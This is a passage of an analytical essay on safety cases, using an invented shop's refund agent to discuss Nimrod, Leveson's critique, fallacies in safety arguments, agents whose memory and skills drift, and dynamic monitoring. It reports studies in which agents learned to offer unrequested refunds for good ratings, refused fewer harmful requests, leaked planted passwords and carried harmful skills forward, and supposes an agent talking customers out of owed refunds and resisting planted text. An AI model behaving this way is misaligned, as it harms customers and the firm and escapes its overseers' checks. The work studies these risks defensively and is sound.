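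The second mechanism becomes more likely as the number of permissions grows. If a safety argument takes 40 hours to write and the shop's agents hold 50 permissions, the arguments will take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's time. People under that pressure will copy old arguments and change the names. Consultants padded military safety cases for a different reason, to justify their invoices, and Haddon-Cave has seen GSN diagrams that were yards long. In both cases, the remedy is to match the effort to the possible loss. A page may be enough for refunds of up to $100, while permission to change the production database warrants much more.

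Readers can easily see that a document is too long or that a consultant wrote it, but the hardest flaw to detect is that the author began with the conclusion. Kelly warns about goals such as "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", which direct the reader to a hazard log where the actual situation is more complicated. The refund argument does the same when it claims that staff find and reverse wrong refunds within 30 days and cites a monthly sample.

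The shop could refuse to activate any permission while the safety argument for it has an open item, unless the finance director signs for that item by name. A rule like this might have stopped the Nimrod safety case. It would not catch a risk that somebody had wrongly marked as closed, which a team in a hurry has a reason to do.

### Audits that checked the paper

In October 1999, two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London and 31 people died. Lord Cullen's inquiry heard evidence about the railway's safety cases, and Haddon-Cave later compared that evidence with his own findings. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told the inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was happening on the ground. Some lacked the skill to do more. Others believed their only job was to check whether the company complied with its accepted safety case,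 so they seldom asked whether the safety case was any good.

An audit of the refund agent could have the same fault, because an auditor who gives a verdict of "supported" takes the policy for granted. To test the safety argument as well, the auditor could sit with the staff during the monthly check, ask how they decide that a refund was wrong, and send the agent a disguised ticket with an instruction hidden in a photograph.

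Lord Cullen's inquiry also heard evidence on who should write safety cases. The assistant chief inspector of railways called the use of outside consultants "completely ineffective", and senior executives said they were surprised by how much their employees contributed. These are only witnesses' opinions. The inquiry began reporting in 2001, the year work started on the Nimrod safety case, yet the Nimrod team still left out the aircraft's operators.

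### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that better habits won't solve the problem. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, restricts the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe, and her objection is to that kind of argument. She sets out the reasoning most plainly in the slides for a talk, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*:

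1. It is always possible to argue that a system is safe, and to produce evidence for it, whether or not the system is safe.
2. People focus on evidence that confirms the goal they have set themselves, and interpret it to fit.
3. Authors whose goal is to prove a system safe will therefore focus on the evidence that it is.
4. So regulators should not certify a system on the basis of an argument that it is safe.

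The last step also assumes that reviewers won't correct the authors' bias. Rae (2014) summarises the dispute in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, and writes that an explicit safety argument may increase confirmation bias and so make good review harder. A reviewer who receives a finished argument may check each step and never think about what the author left out.

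The first three steps describe the refund argument quite well. Its author cited the replayed tickets and omitted the less favourable trial, and didn't have to lie to do so. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* and reports that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

The premise about reviewers is much less certain, and Rae describes it as a scientific disagreement. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor to the same mailing list reports working closely with about a dozen professional assessors and seeing no systematic bias among them. He adds that some companies present the same case for the same equipment whether or not the regulator calls it a safety case. That is one person's impression, and bias is hard to notice in colleagues. Researchers could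 test the premise by giving two groups of reviewers the same test results, including evidence of a serious fault, and giving only one group a safety argument. If Leveson is right, the group with the argument should find the fault less often.

Leveson's slides also overstate the lesson of the Nimrod accident by claiming that the inquiry held the use of safety cases primarily responsible. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, counted the outsourced safety case as one of seven factors. He recommended that the ministry keep safety cases in a slimmer form and called them "invaluable" when used properly.

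She developed an alternative, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which begins with the harm. Analysts work out which limits on a system's behaviour would prevent an accident, then search for ways the system could break them. When analysts applied STPA to an American missile defence system, they found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was working as its designers intended.

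The loophole that lets the refund agent pay $400 in four refunds is this kind of fault. An analyst who asks "How could a customer get $400 without approval?" will probably find it sooner than one who tries to show that the gateway blocks refunds over the limits. But Leveson draws her examples from her own method's successes, so they don't show how often it misses something.

### Three replies

Defenders of safety cases accept that confirmation bias is a problem. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that a good safety case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. Defeaters and counter-cases are ways to do this.

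Others rely on independent review. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, says that offshore oil regulators in Britain and Australia emphasize rigorous challenge so heavily because of confirmation bias. He helped build both systems, so he knows them well but is not neutral. The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser and still failed. Leveson (2014) doubts that the United States could find, or would pay for, enough regulators able to judge whatever argument a company sends them. The shop has no regulator for its refund limits, so its reviewer would be a colleague, perhaps one who wants the head of support to approve his own project.

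The third reply is that every method has this bias. Les Chambers, an engineer who wrote a safety case for an underground railway in Asia, argued to Leveson on the mailing list that developers under any kind of regulation present evidence to a regulator and can choose which evidence to present. Leveson answered that a required process leaves nothing to select, because the company has to follow it. Chambers had already pointed out that a company can hold a required review and file beautiful paperwork about it even if the review was useless.

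Each of them is partly right. A required process can stop authors from choosing which results to report, but it can't make testers try hard. The shop could therefore keep its safety argument and require every such argument to list all tests and trials of the agent from the past year, including those that count against the limit. The refund argument would then have had to include the trial's 1.5% error rate.

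Leveson was also suspicious because of calls about her paper from company lawyers, government staff and engineers, which led her to conclude that some American firms were promoting safety cases to escape the strict hazard analysis their industries required. Wilkinson replies that safety cases were neither cheap nor easy for companies in the North Sea. Both could be right, since a safety case demands more of a company than having no rules, but possibly less than strict rules would. The refund agent's situation is closer to that of the North Sea, because few detailed rules exist for such agents that a firm could escape.

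### The risk case

To counter the bias, Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", as a reminder that the job is to manage risk and not to assume safety. The regulator or the armed services would write them in-house, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. Each aircraft type would have a single concise document, owned by the regulator, and one risk register. He wanted Risk Cases to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

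McDermid and Kelly had suggested a related change to the main claim. Since no system is absolutely safe, they would argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where more work is needed. The refund argument already has a similar top goal, which is that losses stay within what the firm has accepted. To support it, an author has to estimate the losses, which an argument that "the agent is safe" can leave out.

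The new name did not last, and the ministry was among the authorities that rejected it. AI researchers have since revived the term for a second document that argues the other side, which reviewers would read alongside the safety case. Haddon-Cave's risk case would instead have replaced the safety case, as Feakins and colleagues point out. They treat its rejection as a warning about the AI proposal, but it is weak evidence, because the ministry's decision not to replace one document with another does not show whether an opposing document would help a reviewer.

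### Fallacies in real safety arguments

Critics and defenders of safety cases both tend to argue from a few famous examples. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that non-specialists could follow. Two of the researchers read each one separately, marked any faulty reasoning, and then agreed on which of their objections were justified.

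| Safety argument | What its authors argue | Fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation in European airspace | Aircraft can safely fly with less height between them | 29 |
| Whole European airspace | A unified air traffic system can be as safe as the existing patchwork of national ones | 14 |
| Opalinus Clay, Switzerland | The rock is stable enough to store radioactive waste for at least ten million years | 2 |

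The figure of 29 overstates how flawed the first argument is. In 16 of those cases, the evidence did not support the claim it was attached to, and 15 of the 16 came from one repeated pattern of reasoning. Counting that pattern once reduces the total to 15.

In one example, four statements were offered to support the claim that the design of flight crew training was valid, but only one was relevant. The other three established that somebody had specified parts of the training, which doesn't make it good training. The arguments about the whole airspace had a different fault. They based the safety of the system on the safety of each area, and left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next area. The separate daily caps for the shop's refund and returns agents involve the same mistake.

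The two reviewers often disagreed. Judging from their separate tallies, they marked the same passage only about eight times out of 45. This was partly because one of them stopped marking the repeated pattern after the first few cases. But each also found two ambiguous passages in the argument about vertical separation, with no overlap. A second reader is therefore likely to find faults the first missed, and the shop shouldn't be reassured when a single reviewer finds few.

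Greenwell and colleagues turned their results into a list of 33 fallacies in eight groups, for engineers with no training in logic. One is "ignoring available counter-evidence", which fits the missing trial in the refund argument. They left out fallacies about refuting an opponent, because refutations "seldom appear in safety cases". They wrote this in 2006, before GSN had symbols for objections, but their observation supports Leveson's complaint about how people write safety cases in practice.

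The study covers only three arguments, two of them preliminary. Greenwell and colleagues judged the reasoning without assessing whether the systems were safe, and a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is unsound. Researchers would have to look at accidents to find out whether safety cases make systems safer.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Leveson's 2011 paper claims that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objects that she gives no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after offshore safety cases became compulsory, so they can't show how accident rates changed after their introduction. Leveson later argued that Britain's good workplace safety record is at least a century older than its safety cases,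 which makes it poor evidence for them.

She prefers SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which does not use safety cases. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* calls the programme "wildly successful" and says that before 1963 the navy lost a submarine every two to three years on average. Wilkinson thinks the comparison is of little use to the oil industry. One organisation runs a small number of submarine classes, so it can write detailed rules for all of them, whereas many companies run offshore platforms that differ in design and equipment.

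AI agents in general are more like the platforms, since firms build them from different models, tools and data. But ten spending agents that use the same gateway in one shop are more like the submarines. A few fixed rules for those agents, such as a shared daily cap and a ban on splitting refunds, may do more good than ten separate safety arguments.

The most useful study Wilkinson cites is a literature review that the consultancy Vectra wrote for the British safety regulator in 2003. It found good support for the view that offshore safety cases improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way. Views on safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, so its findings are better evidence that people learned from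 writing safety cases than that safety cases reduced deaths.

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins survey the research and conclude that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. All three are safety engineers at the University of York, where GSN began, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem. The main work on the question, a 2017 NASA report by Rinehart and colleagues, relied on existing literature and on interviews in which people described their own practice. Reports of large projects that used safety cases successfully are "little more than detailed anecdotes".

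Evidence on whether safety cases work is lacking because major accidents are rare, few safety cases are public, companies won't share data, and no company wants to pay for the same safety work twice so that researchers can compare the results. Most other safety methods have the same problem. Habli and colleagues therefore think researchers should ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances, instead of asking whether they work. The comparison matters because a company that spends money on a safety case has less to spend on other safety work, such as more testing.

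Habli and colleagues sketch how a study of aircraft software could test whether safety cases work. Some teams would write a safety case in GSN, some would keep a detailed table of hazards, and others would produce the standard certification documents. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to see whether engineers understood the hazards better, and then count safety incidents caused by software over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a clearer argument might make very little difference for a conventional braking system but reduce incidents for an aircraft that taxis by itself. If that is right, safety arguments should be most useful for new kinds of system, such as AI agents.

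Agent permissions would also be easier to study than aircraft. A large firm with 100 similar permissions could write safety arguments for 50 chosen at random, use a fixed checklist for the other 50, and compare the number of wrong actions after six months. Small mistakes such as wrong refunds happen often enough to count. The experiment would reveal little about rare disasters, such as an agent deleting a production database, which are where a safety argument matters most.

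### Safety cases for frontier AI

AI researchers took up safety cases in 2024 partly because other industries already used them. Clymer and colleagues, who sorted safety arguments into four types, presented the safety case as a method used in six British industries. Buhl and colleagues pointed to nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles, but acknowledged that it was unclear what a safety case for frontier AI would look like. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases the same year, and its researchers have since drafted sketches and templates. Hilton and colleagues later listed open problems.

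Feakins and colleagues reply that this history is a reason to use safety cases only if AI developers also adopt the techniques that made them useful. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases justify a finished system. A developer trains a model, tests it, finds nothing alarming, and argues that it is safe to release. Aviation engineers make an engine safe through decisions throughout its development, and testing what happens when a bird flies into it is one step among many. A safety case in this tradition begins when the project does and influences the design.

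Feakins and colleagues find the same habit in several of the AI papers. Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment decisions. Hilton and colleagues propose separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, which Feakins and colleagues think would break up decisions that affect one another. They also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about organisational culture matter only for less capable systems, and suggest that the opposite may be true. The Nimrod safety case is evidence for their view, since most of its failings were organisational.

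The disagreement is partly about emphasis. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Clymer and colleagues say their framework could be adapted to training decisions, and that the other two papers briefly discuss earlier stages. AI developers also have more reason than engine makers to rely on tests. An engineer can calculate the strength of a turbine blade from its design, but nobody can yet work out from the training plan whether a model will deceive its users. This makes it harder to build safety in, but developers can still decide early which data to leave out or which kinds of model not to build.

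Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that developers should write safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report his view that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His objection is close to Leveson's. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to the AI version and not to the original. Their answer is not fully convincing, because the Nimrod's safety case came from the original tradition and had the effect he fears.

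His alternative is also incomplete. Record 14 contains evidence, but the finance director could not tell from it whether a $100 limit was safe. Someone has to reason from the evidence to a decision, and if they don't write that reasoning down, nobody else can check it for mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to collect the evidence first, without a conclusion in mind, and then have someone who gains nothing from the permission write the argument.

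The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case gives both sides some support. The reviewers' complaint that it left out the company's processes and organisation is close to what Feakins and colleagues would have predicted. But the reviewers were not confined to DeepMind's framing of the question, and they could challenge its premise about human oversight because the company had written it down. They had set out to find faults and had three months to do so, so their success doesn't show that a busy manager would do as well.

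The invented shop can't change how its supplier trained the model, but it can let the safety argument shape the permission. Instead, the finance director approved the $100 limit in record 14 before the shop had written the argument meant to support it. By then the head of support had announced faster refunds, so acting on any fault in the argument meant breaking that promise. If the shop had drafted the argument first, it could have handled split refunds by adding a per-order cap to the gateway, when that was a small change nobody had to defend.

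## How documented reasons go out of date when an agent learns

A safety argument describes an agent as it was when somebody tested it. Record 14, for example, covers support agent 2.3 on the supplier's May 2026 model. Suppose that agent makes notes on the complaints it handles and consults those notes when similar complaints arrive. By December it may decide refunds quite differently, even though its version number still matches the record.

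### What can change in an agent

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a learning agent as one that updates itself after each task: θ′ = f(θ, τ, r). θ is the agent's current model, memory, tools and workflow, τ is the record of its actions, r is the feedback on those actions, and θ′ is the agent that starts the next task. For the refund agent, τ could be a conversation with a customer and r the customer's rating.

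Here, an agent learns continuously if its own work keeps changing how it handles later tasks and nobody approves each change. Changes that people make, such as a supplier's new model or an engineer's new instruction, don't count as learning, but they can make old test results just as unreliable.

The table separates the parts that can change. OpenClaw is an agent that runs on a user's own computer, with access to files and passwords. Nous Research describes its agent, Hermes, as self-improving.

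| Part | How it changes | Agents in use in 2026 | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers set by training) | The supplier trains a new version, or the agent retrains itself | Suppliers replace models several times a year; self-training agents are mainly research systems | Customers hear about new models, but less often about changes to existing ones |
| Memory | The agent saves notes and looks them up later | OpenClaw reads and edits its own notes | Nobody, unless someone opens the files |
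| Skills | The agent saves a procedure that worked | Hermes writes its own; Claude Code and Codex can load saved ones | Nobody, unless someone opens the files |
| Prompts | People edit the agent's standing instructions | Coding agents read instruction files at the start of each session | People who follow the file's edit history |
| Tools | Engineers connect a new tool, or its owner changes it | Common | The engineers, but not necessarily whoever accepted the risk |
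| Sub-agents | Engineers or the agent itself add and revise helpers | Some research systems revise their own | As for tools |

Several parts of an agent can change at once. Shajari cites Continual Harness, a research system that revises its own prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory while it works. Prompts also change more often than ordinary documentation. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that developers actively edit coding agents' instruction files and treat them as configuration.

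An agent's memory can change even when nothing new is added, because agents condense and reorganise their notes. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that this can alter which information survives, its recorded source and what the agent may use it for. If the refund agent shortens "customer says the parcel never arrived" to "parcel never arrived", it has recorded an unchecked claim as a fact.

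Suppliers disclose less about model updates than a customer might expect. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight publish release notes, but only two flag changes that affect safety. Customers often request a model by a general name, which the supplier can point at a newer version. For example, "deepseek-chat" covered ten releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine companies publish a central list of the versions behind these names.

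Record 14 tries to keep the model at an exact version. Doing so helps, but it relies on the supplier's word about which version is running. None of the nine companies lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one in its published safety evaluation. The supplier may also change the filters or hidden instructions around a model without changing its weights.

These changes don't affect the agent's account or credentials. The payment gateway checks only the requester's identity and the amount requested, so it handles the agent's requests in December as it did in September.

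### Four ways a reason fails

The evidence may describe an earlier system. A new model is the obvious case, and record 14 lists it as an event that reopens the decision. Slow change is harder to catch. Suppose engineers have fixed the faults that the recheck of the trial exposed, and the agent now gets only 0.5% of its refunds wrong. Over the next ten weeks it saves ten notes, including these:

- Refunds close late-parcel tickets faster than tracking searches do.
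- Regular customers dislike requests for photographs.
- When the courier's website is down, customers who report a lost parcel are usually right.

A supervisor who read the notes one at a time would probably approve them all because each looks harmless. Together, they let a regular customer claim for a late parcel without a photograph or a tracking check. If each of the ten notes adds 0.2 percentage points to the error rate, the rate reaches 2.5%. The shop's expected loss would then be $220 a week ($200 from wrong refunds and $20 from fraud), above the $120 that the finance director accepted.

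Record 14 stays closed throughout. The agent's model and tools are the same, and the record reopens only if a monthly sample finds that more than 3% of refunds are wrong. The sample is unlikely to reveal a single bad note. If staff check one refund in five, or about 170 a month, one bad note adds on average about a third of a wrong refund to the sample.

Conditions can also change beyond what was tested while the agent stays the same, as happened when the Nimrod's owners relied on 30 years of flying by mostly younger aircraft. Suppose a courier strike raises the shop's refunds from 200 a week to 600. Even at the 1% error rate that the safety argument allows, wrong refunds would cost $240 a week, three times the amount calculated for 200 refunds. The tickets may also differ from the ones testers replayed.

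Sometimes a permission grows without a new decision. *Matoi* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a support workflow that issues refunds and keeps the same name after a configuration update adds a data export. In the invented shop, another team might add a step that sends each customer's order history to a survey company. The agent would still be allowed to "resolve cases", but the finance director accepted a risk to the shop's money and never considered the risk to customers' privacy.

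Wang also separates changes to the evidence from changes to the permission, which a check on the evidence alone would miss. In the example, the workflow is about to refund $73 under a limit of $80. If a manager lowers the limit to $40, the earlier analysis of what the workflow does is still correct, but the refund is no longer allowed. If an engineer replaces the program that runs the workflow, the new program may have identical effects, but the old program's approval does not automatically cover it.

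Finally, the people who understood the reason may leave. The accepted loss in Record 14 is "$5,000 a day until someone notices". Suppose the finance director agreed to this because a team leader checked the gateway's total every morning, so she expected someone to notice within a day. Both then leave, and the new team leader doesn't know that anyone relied on the morning check. The figures in the record haven't changed, but the worst loss, once $5,000, could now reach about $150,000 if nobody looks until the monthly check. Like Nygard's newcomer, the new finance director can't tell whether the old decision is still safe.

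### How learning has changed agents' behaviour

The refund agent's ten notes are invented, but experiments have produced a similar failure. Shao and colleagues gave agents a short history of past cases with customers' reactions, then a new request. In one illustration, a service agent learns that refunds earn good ratings and starts offering them to customers who haven't asked. Across 40 such tests in sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in more than 60% of cases, choosing the action that had earned good feedback over the one that served the user or the firm. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the results show that models are susceptible to this failure but don't measure how often it happens in practice.

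In another test, a coding agent summarised its own strategies over three rounds of fixing software bugs. With these summaries in its memory, and no retraining of the model, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Agents can become less safe even when everything in their memory comes from harmless work. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven models. The agents completed ordinary tasks on websites and saved what they learned. When they were then given harmful web tasks, all seven carried out more of them than before. To check whether longer prompts caused the increase, the researchers retested five of the models, replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length.

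| Model | Harmful tasks completed without memory | With memories of harmless tasks | With extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The drop in safety therefore came from the content of the memories. In the cases that had turned unsafe, the researchers found that most of the memories explained how to complete a task but not when to stop. The agents became less safe when they retrieved more of these memories. Memories of refusing harmful requests reduced the problem, but the agents then refused some harmless requests too.

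Counting a deployed agent's mistakes over time isn't enough to tell whether a trend comes from the agent's learning or from a change in its surroundings. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 1,867 emails sent at Enron, an energy company, as it approached collapse. Violations such as leaks of confidential information mounted both for an agent with memory and for one without, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

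They therefore varied only the memory. Every 200 interactions, they froze an office assistant's memory and asked it the same 40 questions. They counted a violation only if the assistant answered safely without its memory and the unsafe content came from something it had stored. In two invented offices, the rate typically rose as the memory grew, reaching 30% to 50% for designs that search their whole history, but it stayed at about 10% to 20% for a design that favours recent events. The researchers chose questions that had caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see.

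They also tested OpenClaw and a similar agent on 20 programming jobs, with newer models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In all seven combinations of model and agent, the agents exposed planted passwords more often as their memory filled with routine work. Opus had the smallest increase. No agent pointed out that it was doing something unsafe.

Learned skills can carry a harmful instruction into later work. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local settings files to a team address, and to save it as the standard script. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent sends a settings file outside the organisation.

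The study tested 21 combinations of an agent (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes or OpenClaw) and a method of saving skills. Each agent worked through sequences of nine harmful and nine harmless tasks, then started a new session with three harmless ones. Only the saved skills carried over. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. When harmless tasks replaced the harmful ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. All four agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the results provide little evidence about the models that Anthropic and OpenAI supply.

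That fall is compatible with the finding that harmless memories make agents less safe, because Zhao and colleagues' agents faced harmful requests at the end, while Mao and colleagues' agents faced harmless ones. For the refund agent, Zhao and colleagues' result casts doubt on the claim that it resists text planted by fraudsters, even if its memory contains only cases from honest customers. Mao and colleagues' result suggests what could happen after a fraudster succeeds once and the agent saves the method as a good way to close a ticket.

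According to *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), five well-known methods that let agents keep what they learn do not test whether the agent still handles its earlier tasks correctly.

### Models that change under the same name

An agent with no memory can still change if its supplier alters the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, both run under the same model name in the supplier's programming interface. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in long conversations, and in October the balance had reversed. Different teams ran the two tests, but they got similar results for ChatGPT-4o, so a difference in method is a less likely explanation.

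A dated version of a model may not be stable either. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on how an AI evaluator, a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024, influences the preferences of an agent that adapts to it. In May 2026 the measured influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June, with the same procedure and version, it was exactly zero in all eight runs. The researchers conclude that the supplier silently updated the model. That is plausible, but a fault in the experiment that their checks missed could also have produced eight exact zeros.

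Smaller differences need more caution, because a model can answer the same question differently twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which an unchanged version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next, but chance explains this as well as a hidden update does. The shop would need to repeat its tests on an unchanged agent to learn how large a difference can arise by chance.

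### Whether documents keep up

*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) studied 52,227 language models on the main website for sharing them. For 40.87% of the changes to model weights, neither the version name nor the documentation reflected the change. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) found that people who change a model file on the same website frequently edit its description too. The two findings are compatible because an edited description need not mention what changed. But the claim in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) that major updates "rarely trigger corresponding updates" to documentation looks too strong.

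Instructions to agents also go out of date. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, used an existing tool to search coding agents' instruction files for references to code that no longer existed. The tool flagged at least one such reference in 23% of 356 software projects, and about 1.3% of all the references it could check. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references and found that 32 were clearly out of date. The true share of projects could be lower than 23% because of these false alarms, or higher because the tool missed anything developers had added to a file after its first version.

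Outdated instructions matter more for an agent than for a person, who might notice that they no longer fit and ask. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers made a project's instructions conflict with its code, and coding agents followed the instructions.

Safety commitments change too, which matters if the shop's argument relies on a promise from its model supplier. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI developers' published safety frameworks. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the significant changes, the developer's account of the revision did not say which commitment had changed and how. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general type of commitment is counted as enough. On the stricter standard, accounts failed to specify changes that weakened commitments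 more often than changes that strengthened them (70% against 52%). An AI system did the first round of coding and Zhu alone checked it, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the findings.

### Whether a learning agent can have a safety case

These results support a serious objection to the whole method. Evidence about an agent's behaviour goes out of date when the agent updates itself, so a safety case for a learning agent always describes an earlier version of it. The refund agent issues about 29 refunds a day. If it learns from each one and its tests take a day to run, it will have updated itself about 29 times before anyone reads the results. Engineers could test a frozen copy, but the results would describe that copy and not the agent that is still issuing refunds.

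Many updates don't make the documented reasons expire. One note about a courier's opening hours is unlikely to make 3,000 replayed tickets worthless, and the office assistant that favoured recent events stayed fairly steady as its history grew. But the shop can't assume that its own agent will be as steady, and each of the ten notes would have passed if tested on its own. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats as an open question whether an agent can preserve a safety property while repeatedly changing itself without human input.

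Limits outside the agent hold however it behaves, so a test of the payment gateway remains good evidence after the agent has learned something. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) applies this idea to an agent that rewrites the software that runs it. The safeguards are all in parts of the system that the agent can't modify. They include an isolated environment and a check that rejects edits to anything the agent isn't allowed to change. The researchers recommend the same arrangement to anyone who deploys such an agent.

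A learning agent can therefore have a safety case, but for a weaker claim. The shop can still argue that it will lose at most $5,000 a day. Old tests can't support the claim that it will lose about $100 a week, and the finance director may not want to grant the permission without that claim. Outside limits also protect against only one of the four failures. The gateway will keep enforcing its cap during a courier strike, after another team adds a data export, and after the last person who checked the daily total has left, but in each case the reasons for accepting the risk will be out of date.

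The reply also depends on the refund argument's assumptions that the agent can't pay out money any other way and can't break into the gateway. A new tool or skill could make either assumption false. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar point about robots, which may do things after an update that their existing monitors and recovery routines were not built for. Going back to the old software does not repair the damage. The shop could restore the agent's memory to last week's version, but it would still have to recover the money already paid out.

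A harder problem is that an agent can do more harm with the same permitted action as it becomes more capable. This hardly affects the gateway's cap, because losing a dollar does the shop the same harm however capable the agent is. Most limits measure harm less directly. For example, a limit of one email per complaint restricts how often the agent writes to customers but not what it can persuade them to do.

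Suppose the agent learns that tickets close quickly when customers drop their claims, and becomes good at talking them out of refunds. If it persuades 50 customers a week to give up $60 each that the shop owes them, they lose $3,000 a week in total. The gateway pays out less than before, and every email is within the limit. The shop could stop the agent from sending emails, but then it could no longer answer complaints. To justify keeping that permission, the shop needs evidence about how the agent behaves now.

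## Making permissions depend on current evidence

Under record 14, a new model version reopens the decision about the refund agent. The record doesn't cover what the agent may do until somebody makes a new decision, so the gateway will keep paying refunds of up to $100. To close this gap, the shop has to monitor whatever its reasons for granting the permission depend on, and reduce the permission when those reasons no longer hold.

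### Dynamic safety cases

Engineers usually write a safety case to get a system approved, and they expect it to last. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the traditional view that an argument shouldn't need frequent updates, and that having to update it after the system enters service means it was never valid. People who hold this view have a reason not to update an outdated argument.

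Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed that engineers keep revising the safety case for as long as the system is in use. Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, presents this as a cycle of four activities. Applied to the assumption that fraudsters make at most 20 attempts a week on the refund agent, the cycle would go like this:

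1. Identify the doubts in the argument. Nothing supports the figure of 20.
2. Monitor something measurable that bears on each doubt. Staff count the suspicious tickets every week.
3. Analyse what a new measurement does to the argument. At 40 attempts a week, the expected loss reaches the $120 that the finance director accepted.
4. Respond by changing the system or the argument. The shop could require approval for more refunds until the attempts stop.

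The measured quantities are safety performance indicators. Suppose the invented shop has now repaired the faults that reviewers found in its argument. Staff check every refund within 30 days, the gateway limits each order to $100 in total without approval, and new tests that include photographs support the claims about wrong refunds and fraud. Its indicators might be these:

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold for review |
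|---|---|---|
| G2: the gateway blocks refunds over the limits | Daily total in the payment log | Above $5,900, which is the cap plus the overrun that the finance director accepted |
| G3: at most 1% of refunds are wrong | Wrong refunds that staff find each week, out of about 200 | Three or more |
| G4: planted text obtains a refund in at most 1% of attempts | Suspicious tickets each week, and how many obtained a refund | More than 20, or any that succeeded |
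| G5: staff find and reverse wrong refunds within 30 days | Age of the oldest unchecked refund | 21 days |

Software can do some of this work. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* describes a tool that links a safety case to evidence as it arrives, uses the indicators to evaluate each claim, and shows developers which claims have failed. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, connect such measurements to the risk assessment inside the safety case. Cârlan and colleagues (2024) applied dynamic safety cases to frontier AI.

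The idea is much more common in research than in practice. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, about robots that work alongside people, reports that practical applications are scarce. Cârlan, Gallina and Soima reviewed ways to maintain safety cases and found that safety standards recommend updating a safety case after every change but don't explain how. They also found that companies still make these updates by hand, which is expensive and leads to errors.

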